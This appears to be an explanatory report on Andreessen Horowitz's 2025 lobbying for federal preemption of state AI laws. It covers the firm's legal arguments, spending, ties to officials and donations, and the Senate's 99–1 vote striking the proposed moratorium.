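# Andreessen Horowitz in Washington, 2025: lobbying, government ties and the push for federal preemption of state AI laws

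## What Andreessen Horowitz is and what it asked of Washington

Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. It raises money from investors and buys stakes in young technology companies, hoping that a few will grow very large. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz started the firm shortly after the 2008 financial crisis. It is also called a16z, after the 16 letters between the first and last letters of its name. During 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, the firm became a leading outside voice on AI policy in Washington. It mainly asked for federal law to replace many of the AI laws that states were writing.

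### The firm and its turn to politics

At the start of 2026 a16z managed $90 billion, according to the Bloomberg profile *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026). Its AI investments include stakes in OpenAI and Meta as well as in young companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Birnbaum and Seddiq list SpaceX, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Airbnb and the weapons maker Anduril among its other holdings, and report that a16z had invested in ten of the fifteen most valuable venture-backed private companies.

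The firm first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, mostly on cryptocurrency and defense procurement. In July 2024, its founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which defined "Little Tech" as startups, in contrast to the "Big Tech incumbents", and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Its main charge was regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. The founders promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, whatever their party. That same month, both men explained why they were backing Trump, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recounts, and Andreessen gave $2.5 million to the campaign.

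### Why state laws became the issue

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating something, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Both require an existing federal law, as *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains at length. A president generally cannot preempt state law by executive order, and Congress had passed no general AI law.

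MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts more than 1,000 AI bills across all fifty states in 2025, of which fewer than 11 percent became law. The firm's essays also cite the 1,000 figure, but it is a poor measure of what an AI developer faced, partly because it includes 301 bills on deepfakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only measures that could affect how private companies build or deploy AI, and found 210 bills in 42 states, about 20 of which had passed. That is far fewer than 1,000, though still a lot for a company without a lawyer to read.

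The industry calls this situation a "patchwork". Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has recorded the post in its file on him.

### Regulate use, not development

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had set out the longer version in February, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American policymakers with a competitive model. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argues that Congress should make any rules on the design, construction and performance of AI models, because a model crosses state lines as soon as anyone offers it online. He writes that Texas and California should not set policy for AI models, just as they did not set American space policy. He argues that states should go on enforcing their own laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil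 rights and antitrust when someone uses AI to break them.

The argument about startups is that state laws that only inconvenience a large platform may put a small company out of business. A large platform may employ hundreds of lawyers and can spare engineers to alter a product for one state. A startup may have no lawyer, and every engineer it moves to compliance stops building the product.

There is some evidence for this. In a later essay the firm cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. The study supports the claim that heavy regulation hurts small firms more, but the law is a single rulebook for the whole European Union, so the study provides little evidence on whether fifty different rulebooks are worse than one. A demanding federal law would presumably do the same damage, which helps explain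 why a16z asked for a federal standard that was light as well as uniform.

Perault's essay also raised the idea of a moratorium, a fixed-length ban on state regulation, which a bipartisan House task force on AI had discussed in a report. Perault wrote that a pause could allow a national approach to form while the technology was young, and would leave states free to regulate after "an initial learning period". He did not specify a length or endorse the idea outright. The firm published the essay months before Congress took up a ten-year moratorium.

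In March 2025 the firm sent the White House its advice for the administration's planned AI Action Plan. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked for federal leadership over the market for AI models, a new National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing power and data, and a statement that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models. They also stated the firm's main principle, that regulation should target harms rather than model development. They noted that the law already treats computers this way, since it forbids using one to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one.

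The computer is a convenient example, but governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because punishing a company after people are hurt is a poor substitute for making its products safe. Enforcement after the fact suits harms such as fraud, where there is a wrongdoer to find and a loss that a court can price. It works less well when the damage is very large or came from a developer's own decision to skip a test. Ramaswamy and colleagues dismissed rules on development as a response to "speculative fear", and much of the dispute is about whether that fear is justified. People who think AI models are fairly likely to cause severe harm will want precautions before release, which will seem wasteful to anyone who thinks such harm unlikely.

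### The dormant Commerce Clause argument

In September 2025, two months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, a16z published an argument that did not depend on a vote in Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this power implies a limit on the states. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

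Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, break the doctrine into three rules:

- A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favor its own.
- A state may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" next to the law's local benefits. Lawyers call this weighing Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule about packing cantaloupes.
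- A state may not regulate conduct that happens wholly outside its borders.

Perault and Ramaswamy, who is the firm's chief legal and policy officer, based their case on excessive burdens and extraterritorial reach. They did not rely on discrimination against out-of-state companies, since few AI bills favor local ones. They gave three examples. California's AB 1018 would require developers to evaluate their systems for discriminatory effects and submit to outside audits. Colorado's SB 205, already enacted, imposed similar duties. New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, would require certain developers to write safety protocols, describe their testing and put safeguards in place against "critical harm". They argued that a developer in Washington State could be liable under the RAISE Act without ever dealing with a New Yorker, if another company built on its model and offered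 the result in New York.

The obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that producers could change all their farms, run a separate line for California, or leave the California market. The cost of complying was not enough by itself to make the law unconstitutional.

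Perault and Ramaswamy answer that AI developers lack those choices. A company that publishes an open-source model, which anyone may download and adapt, cannot keep it out of New York. Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. And a developer cannot describe the risks of its model for one state only. This is the best part of the essay, and a legal memo written for a lobbying group that a16z helped to found partly supports it. The memo, Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists among the best remaining candidates for a challenge laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state. But it also finds states on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state. It adds that a challenge under Pike is relatively unlikely to succeed where a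 company can block users by location.

That last point matters a great deal for chatbots and other services that run on a company's own servers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that AI companies already adjust their products to different privacy and consumer laws around the world. The a16z argument is therefore somewhat convincing for downloadable models but not very convincing for the hosted products most people use.

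The commerce argument is weaker on the benefits of the state laws. Perault and Ramaswamy claim that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contains any provision that strengthens protection against unsafe AI, only costly procedure. Yet they also warn that the RAISE Act could stop a developer from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is more than a procedural requirement. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) objects that the claim about benefits is a policy judgment with which New York's legislature evidently disagreed, and he doubts that a federal court would overrule the legislature. He calls the commerce argument "legally dubious" for the state laws that its supporters most often attack, and presumes that a16z's version was behind Trump's December executive order.

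Some on the right also doubted the argument. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* points out that the doctrine mainly concerns discrimination, while state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike. Supporters of the argument reply, as R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* does, that AI is far more closely tied to interstate commerce than older technologies were.

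The argument could still succeed. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep Pike balancing, and four would have let the pork producers' suit go ahead. In a16z's panel discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said that only four justices had accepted the reasoning about producers' choices, though lower courts may have to follow it anyway. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales outside the state. Another panelist, Allon Kedem, noted that state courts might avoid the problem by reading an AI law to cover only products used or sold in the state.

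By April 2026 the firm had conceded, in Ramaswamy and Perault's *The Evidence Gap* (2026), that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a law's costs against its benefits well. Ramaswamy and Perault asked whether costs of $2 for every $1 of benefit are clearly excessive, or whether it takes $3 or $4. They proposed that governments collect the missing evidence. The admission weakens their September 2025 essay, which had found the costs of the New York and California bills immense and the benefits doubtful without much data on either.

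That month xAI sued over Colorado's law, partly under the Commerce Clause. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, but relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection instead. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### The December roadmap

a16z published its fullest statement of what Congress should enact, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, in mid-December 2025, at about the time of the executive order. The roadmap has nine pillars. Several would find few opponents, such as applying existing criminal and civil rights law to people who use AI, training workers, funding research and modernizing government services. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons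 or evading human control, though the roadmap proposes no matching duty for developers.

The pillar on transparency does put a duty on them. Developers of base models, the general models on which other products run, would have to disclose:

- who built the model;
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
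- its terms of service or license.

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets. Most of the proposed disclosures already appear on ordinary product pages. None of them concern safety tests, known dangers or accidents, which the RAISE Act was written to address. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes a16z on state laws, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the disclosures cover only rudimentary facts and that the plan does little about the technology's dangers. The roadmap argues that heavier requirements favor companies with compliance departments and that disclosure should help consumers choose, like a nutrition label, although nutrition labels also list contents that may be unhealthy, such as salt.

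The roadmap keeps February's division of federal and state roles and adds detail. Congress would lead in regulating model development. States would keep their laws on harmful use, including children's safety and mental health, and a "safe harbor" would protect those laws and private injury suits from preemption. This plan would restrict states much less than a moratorium on most state AI laws.

How much the roadmap would limit states depends on where the line between AI development and use falls, and Colorado's law against AI discrimination shows why that line is hard to draw. The roadmap says civil rights law should apply when a company's AI tool discriminates in hiring. Yet a16z listed Colorado's law as constitutionally suspect because it required developers to take precautions in advance. The firm would therefore let states punish bad outcomes but bar them from requiring much effort to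 prevent them. Congress would take over prevention, which for most models would consist of requiring five disclosures.

### How little is Little Tech?

All of these texts are written in support of startups, but critics doubt that startups are the main beneficiaries. a16z owns stakes in some of the world's largest technology companies, and Techdirt points to Andreessen's seat on Meta's board. Venture firms also make money when a large company buys one of their startups. Birnbaum and Seddiq note that the firm has not lobbied for antitrust action against the largest technology companies, even though its founding manifesto complains of monopolies and cartels.

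Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, had agreed that the strictest duties should fall only on the largest companies, and he asked a16z's policy staff how to define small, medium and large developers. By his account, reported by Bloomberg, they suggested that a developer with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products should count as small. Bores said this would have exempted practically every company on earth. A super PAC that a16z helped to fund later targeted him.

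Ramaswamy's reply to the general charge is that startups can't compromise the way large companies can. He told Bloomberg that a startup with only a few people has no lawyers to handle new rules, as a large company does. Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they were open to a deal on federal AI standards, while a16z rejected proposals with significant new duties for developers.

This is a fair point about the cost of rules, and it shows that a16z was not simply repeating what the biggest companies wanted. But a size threshold could exempt small startups, and Bores had offered one. The firm has reason to think a threshold would not fully protect them, since duties on a large developer's open model could affect the small companies that build on it. That might justify a careful definition of "small", but it is hard to see how it justifies $50 billion.

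## Its lobbyists, its spending and its former partners in government

a16z spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024, by the count of Birnbaum and Seddiq. That is a lot for a venture capital firm but modest for a large technology company. The figure also leaves out the founders' friendships and donations, and the former colleagues who had taken government jobs.

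### What lobbying reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter, unless they spend very little. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company must state its total spending on lobbying, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the names of its lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It does not have to name the officials they met. Because the company reports one total for all subjects, the filings don't show how much of the $3.53 million went to AI.

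The law counts people as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. Marc Andreessen probably doesn't meet that definition. Birnbaum and Seddiq, citing people close to the White House, report that he often spoke to Trump by phone about technology policy and kept in touch with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. He also hosted private dinners for members of Congress. At a two-hour dinner in late 2025 with the Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Mike Lee, he reportedly talked mostly about books and podcasts on AI.

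The House guidance gives the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with an official. The contractor must report the cost of the trip and a share of the executive's pay, but not the executive's name. By the same rule, a call from Andreessen to Trump about an AI bill would add a little to the total a16z reports but would not otherwise appear in its filing. A dinner conversation about books may not count as lobbying.

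Federal lobbying reports also exclude the cost of buying advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress, and most lobbying of state governments, whose laws were a16z's main complaint. From the start of 2025 to mid-2026, a16z paid one California lobbying firm $360,000, partly to oppose AI bills there, according to the Revolving Door Project.

### How the spending compares

*Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, gives 2025 lobbying totals for several large companies. The a16z figure in the table comes from Bloomberg.

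| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much |
| a16z | $3.53 million | about double |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up about 70% |

Meta spent more than seven times as much on lobbying as a16z. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter alone. By comparison, a16z averaged about $880,000 a quarter over the year. But a16z spent far more than other venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Bessemer Venture Partners, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq.

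It is easy to overstate the firm's total by counting some payments twice. The Revolving Door Project puts a16z's own federal lobbying at $6.24 million for 2023 through 2025, then lists what the firm paid outside lobbyists over the same years:

- Mehlman Consulting: $620,000
- Cornerstone Government Affairs: $420,000
- Miller Strategies: $410,000
- BGR Government Affairs: $270,000
- McDermott: at least $40,000

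These payments come to about $1.76 million. A company must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total, so the $6.24 million should already include them. So should the $3.53 million, assuming Bloomberg took it from a16z's own reports.

a16z's number of lobbyists doesn't set it apart either. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. If a16z had unusual influence over AI policy, its lobbying budget is a poor explanation. Its access to officials, and how far they already agreed with it, probably mattered more.

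### The lobbying team

Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, spent more than a decade as a House of Representatives staffer. He was deputy staff director of the Financial Services Committee, where he worked on cryptocurrency bills for Patrick McHenry, its senior Republican, according to his biography on a16z's website. Before that he was policy director of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which major bills reach the House floor. That experience is useful to a firm that wants to attach a contested measure to a larger bill.

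McCune first joined a16z to run government affairs for its crypto arm, as The Block's *Andreesen Horowitz hires McHenry staffer as new head of government affairs* reported. In January 2025 the firm hired Josh Arnold from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Arnold is a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, also lists Sydney Paul, Benjamin Napier and Michael David Reed among the firm's in-house lobbyists.

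BGR Government Affairs began work for a16z on March 1, 2025. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) gives the subject as "AI and digital assets" and names seven lobbyists. They include Matt Hoffmann, a former staff director of the House Financial Services Committee and former aide to Paul Ryan, the former Republican speaker; Jennifer Brown, a former banking counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader; and Keaghan Ames, who came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an agency that crypto companies hoped would become their main regulator.

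Those backgrounds are at least as relevant to crypto as to AI, and crypto seems to have been a large part of the firm's agenda. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* reproduces two registrations, one covering securities law, commodities law and digital assets, and another that adds health care and AI. Congress.wiki's summary of the filings begins with digital assets, especially which federal agency should oversee crypto. BGR, Mehlman and Miller Strategies lobbied on both AI and digital assets, while Cornerstone lobbied on technology, crypto and energy.

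Defense lobbying is harder to trace because none of a16z's main outside contracts from 2023 to 2025 lists defense, though it was an early priority for the firm. In early 2026, a16z paid another firm, Zero Mile Strategies, $25,000 to lobby on how the government buys goods and services. The $3.53 million is therefore an upper limit on a16z's reported AI lobbying for 2025, and the true amount was probably much lower.

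### The American Innovators Network

In April 2025 a16z helped start a separate lobbying group, the American Innovators Network. Its other founding partners were the startup investor Y Combinator and three technology companies, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Axios (2025) reported that the group would register to lobby and would work on state and federal policy. Vanessa Day, its executive director, was a former adviser to Paul Ryan and a vice president at Targeted Victory, Arnold's old firm.

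New York became an early target. In June the network sent state legislators a memo opposing the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, and planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network eventually spent more than $350,000 in the state, according to Bloomberg.

The memo supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but warned that the bills could expose teachers, domestic violence services and students to rules meant for companies like OpenAI. That warning doesn't fit the RAISE Act well, whose safety duties fell on large developers. It may have applied better to the other two bills, which covered AI developers more broadly. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored one of them, replied that she had not yet seen a bill the industry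 was willing to support substantively.

The American Innovators Network also pressed Congress, promising in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* to have supporters in all fifty states contact their senators. A group like this lets a16z make its case through startups, which may well share its views and are more sympathetic than a firm managing $90 billion. The network's spending in New York does not appear in a16z's federal total.

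### Former staff and allies in government

Andreessen began advising on government jobs before Trump took office. *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader*, a January 2025 Washington Post report by Zakrzewski and Alemany, cited three unnamed people who said he had been recruiting and interviewing candidates for jobs across the incoming administration. An unnamed person who spoke to Trump regularly told the Post that Andreessen had also advised on defense and intelligence posts. Andreessen himself said on a podcast that he was interviewing candidates and that their caliber was "very high". The Post also found that at least ten of Trump's picks had professional ties to Andreessen, Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel, though that count doesn't show whom Andreessen had recommended.

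Sriram Krishnan is the former a16z partner who mattered most for AI policy. He spent four years at the firm and announced his departure in November 2024. Trump named him senior White House policy adviser for AI the following month, and he held the post until the end of June 2026. The policy a16z most wanted was federal preemption of state AI laws. Krishnan and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, worked with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council to push for it, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

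Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee and later a managing partner, was a more senior figure at the firm, but his government job gave him no direct say over state AI laws. The Senate confirmed him as director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, by 49 votes to 46 on July 9, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Personnel Chief as Federal Layoffs Loom*, 2025). He took office five days later. That December, his agency launched the U.S. Tech Force, a program to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists. Kupor said he hoped more people from private companies would spend a couple of years in government (Fortune, 2026), which could give the technology industry more allies in federal agencies.

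Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at a16z, was acting chief AI officer at the Department of Health and Human Services before he joined OpenAI in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group also notes that a16z lobbied the department, which in December 2025 proposed to drop some disclosure requirements for developers of health software that uses AI. It offers no evidence that Bowman-Davis was involved in the proposal.

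In early 2025, Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, head of policy at the firm's crypto arm, to lead the CFTC. The White House withdrew the nomination that fall, even though the firm had lobbied on crypto policy for years.

Sacks came from his own venture firm, Craft Ventures, and was an ally of a16z rather than a former employee, though he is often grouped with these men. He met the firm's lobbyists frequently, according to unnamed sources in Birnbaum and Seddiq, and a16z's known closeness to him and Krishnan made congressional aides more willing to deal with it.

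### Which ethics rules applied

The main limit on such officials is a criminal conflict-of-interest law. It bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. A Defense Department nominee's agreement on the Office of Government Ethics website has the standard wording (OGE, 2025).

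Fortune (2025) reported that, under his agreement, Kupor would resign from a16z, forfeit any share of fund profits he had not yet fully earned, and sell other investments. He had given up his management role in 32 of the firm's funds but would remain a passive investor in 38, so he could still profit when their startups did well.

The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 that let him work on AI and crypto policy while keeping some of his investments. He sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One.

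Krishnan was subject to the same law. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits him with helping to broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. a16z owns part of xAI, so if he kept any share in the firm's funds, he may have had to recuse himself from the xAI deal or obtain a waiver.

These rules work best for a decision about one company, such as a contract. A separate federal regulation generally keeps officials out of cases where a recent employer is a party, but a16z is not a party to a national policy on state laws. So a former partner with no remaining stake could help write the policy his old firm wanted without breaking any of these rules. He might also believe in the policy, which ethics rules don't address.

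### Donations to Trump's committees

Published accounts of Andreessen's support for Trump differ, partly because they count different committees. The often-cited $2.5 million can't have gone to Trump's own campaign committee, since federal law limits an individual's gifts to a candidate to a few thousand dollars per election. The Revolving Door Project breaks his donations down by recipient:

- $4.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, for the 2024 election;
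- $844,600 to the Trump 47 Committee, which raised money jointly for Trump's campaign and Republican Party committees;
- $3 million to MAGA Inc., another pro-Trump super PAC, in spring 2025.

That makes about $8.3 million, more than twice what a16z spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The $2.5 million may be an early part of the gifts to Right for America. The firm and its two founders have together given MAGA Inc. $12 million, half of it in March 2026, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams quotes.

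The firm and its staff also gave to Democrats. Follow the Crypto, which tracks political spending by the crypto industry, shows that they gave about $480,000 to the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in the 2026 election cycle and about $189,000 to the Democrats'. Ben Horowitz and his partner Chris Dixon each gave $7,000 to Katherine Clark, a leading House Democrat. These donations are partly consistent with the founders' promise to support politicians of either party, but no Democrat received support comparable to the millions given to support Trump.

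### The "first outside call" and the "veto power" claim

In February 2026 Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that a16z was regularly the "first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considering moves on AI. The officials and aides called McCune. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm had "veto power" over nearly all AI proposals.

Both claims rest on unnamed sources, but the claim about the calls is stronger. Several current and former aides in the White House and Congress described the calls, and they were in a position to know whom their offices consulted. The veto claim comes from one former official and is harder to check, because a vetoed proposal would never have appeared.

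Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, responded on the record that only Trump has a veto over government policy. McCune also said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. These denials are about who makes the final decision, so they don't contradict the report that officials called a16z first. Both men also had good reason to play down any role the firm had. Doug Calidas, who lobbies against a16z on state laws and so has reason to play up its influence, called it possibly the most powerful single lobbying organization he had seen in recent years.

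The claim about access is probably true, but the one about a veto is doubtful if taken literally, since officials who already favored light regulation would have rejected many of the same proposals without a16z's help. Later events also count against a lasting veto. In June 2026, after Sacks had stepped back and while Krishnan was preparing to leave, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other AI developers, which is much heavier regulation than anything in a16z's roadmap.

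## Three attempts to override state AI laws: the budget bill, the defense bill and the executive order

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried three times to override state AI laws. The Senate struck a moratorium from the budget bill in July, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order, which could not void a state law by itself. a16z campaigned openly for the moratorium. It reportedly played a more central role in the defense bill attempt and the order, but the evidence for this comes from unnamed sources.

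### The House moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that carried most of Trump's domestic agenda. They placed it in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. The version the House passed would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but most would have had no effect until 2035.

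The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, which seems to cover an ordinary credit score. An AI system could be any "hardware, tool, or utility" that ran partly on AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that this wording would have stopped states from placing special rules on AI data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures gave the same warning at the time. The text doesn't mention data centers, so a court might have disagreed.

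States could still have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also have kept a law that met all of these conditions:

- its main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, or to speed up permits and similar procedures for adopting it;
- it set no substantive requirement for AI, on matters such as design, data handling, liability or taxes, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way;
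- any fee was reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable non-AI systems.

Because the bill joined the conditions with "and", a general consumer protection law would have qualified only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. Presumably no such law has that purpose. A court might have held that general laws don't "regulate AI", but states would have had to litigate to find out.

The moratorium also went further than a16z's published position that Congress should govern how companies build models while states police harmful uses. The House text would have blocked state laws on use too, such as one requiring employers to tell job applicants when software screens them, unless the penalty was criminal.

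Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to strike the moratorium during a markup of more than 26 hours, but lost 29–24. On May 22 the full House passed the bill 215–214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). All 215 votes in favor came from Republicans. Because the vote was on Trump's whole tax bill, it is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium, which some conservative House Republicans later vowed to oppose.

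### How the ban became a condition on broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which let them pass the bill in the Senate by simple majority. Reconciliation bills must follow the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A flat ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. The $500 million in the House text didn't solve this problem, because it went to the Commerce Department and the ban would have bound the states whether or not anyone spent the money.

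Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of a grant. His committee's version, released on June 5, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service. The commerce secretary could withhold that money from states that regulated AI, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. It warned that the text also seemed to let private parties sue to enforce the ban, and that these lawsuits had no such connection to spending.

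This appeared to make the ban much weaker, because a state could keep its laws by turning down the money. Divided equally, $500 million is $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily do without. But senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said states could still lose the $42 billion that Congress had given BEAD in 2021, or about $840 million a state. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, cleared the provision in late June after the committee specified that the condition would not cover all of the older money.

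### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise and the 99–1 vote

Every Democrat opposed the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators in a vote on the moratorium. At least four had doubts by June 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had promised to remove the moratorium. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long", and Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating.

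Blackburn was defending a Tennessee law that protects musicians and other artists from unauthorized AI imitation. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years. eWeek's *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws* reported that the moratorium would bind only states that claimed part of the new $500 million. The new text let states keep enforcing certain kinds of general law, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

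The listed laws were safe only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law against AI imitations of singers burdens AI almost by design, and Institute for Law & AI staff concluded that the text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. More than 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations made a similar objection in a statement that Cantwell's office circulated. Supporters read the text differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* describes the list as a few added examples of laws that were already exempt, and Neil Chilson of the tech-backed Abundance Institute thought it made protection more likely. The phrase was so vague that courts would have had to interpret it, which gave a senator trying to protect one law a good reason to vote no.

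Blackburn withdrew her support late on June 30. She said the provision could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1, during a series of votes that lasted 27 hours according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

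The lopsided vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Tillis cast the only no vote, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. The moratorium's supporters had probably already lost once Blackburn defected, and they had little to gain from going on record against 17 governors of their own party.

### Why opponents won

Those governors were probably the hardest opponents for Republican senators to dismiss. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led them in a letter that backed the tax bill and "American AI dominance" but opposed giving up states' power to protect their citizens, according to Government Technology's *U.S. Senate Votes to Strike Moratorium on AI Regulation*. The letter gave conservative senators a way to oppose the moratorium without opposing Trump. Forty state attorneys general also objected. Cantwell's statement on the Senate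 Commerce Committee site, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, notes that opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

An Institute for Family Studies poll found that voters opposed the moratorium by three to one. The institute is not neutral, since it later signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking the Senate to preserve states' right to regulate further. Still, the result fits how Republican politicians behaved.

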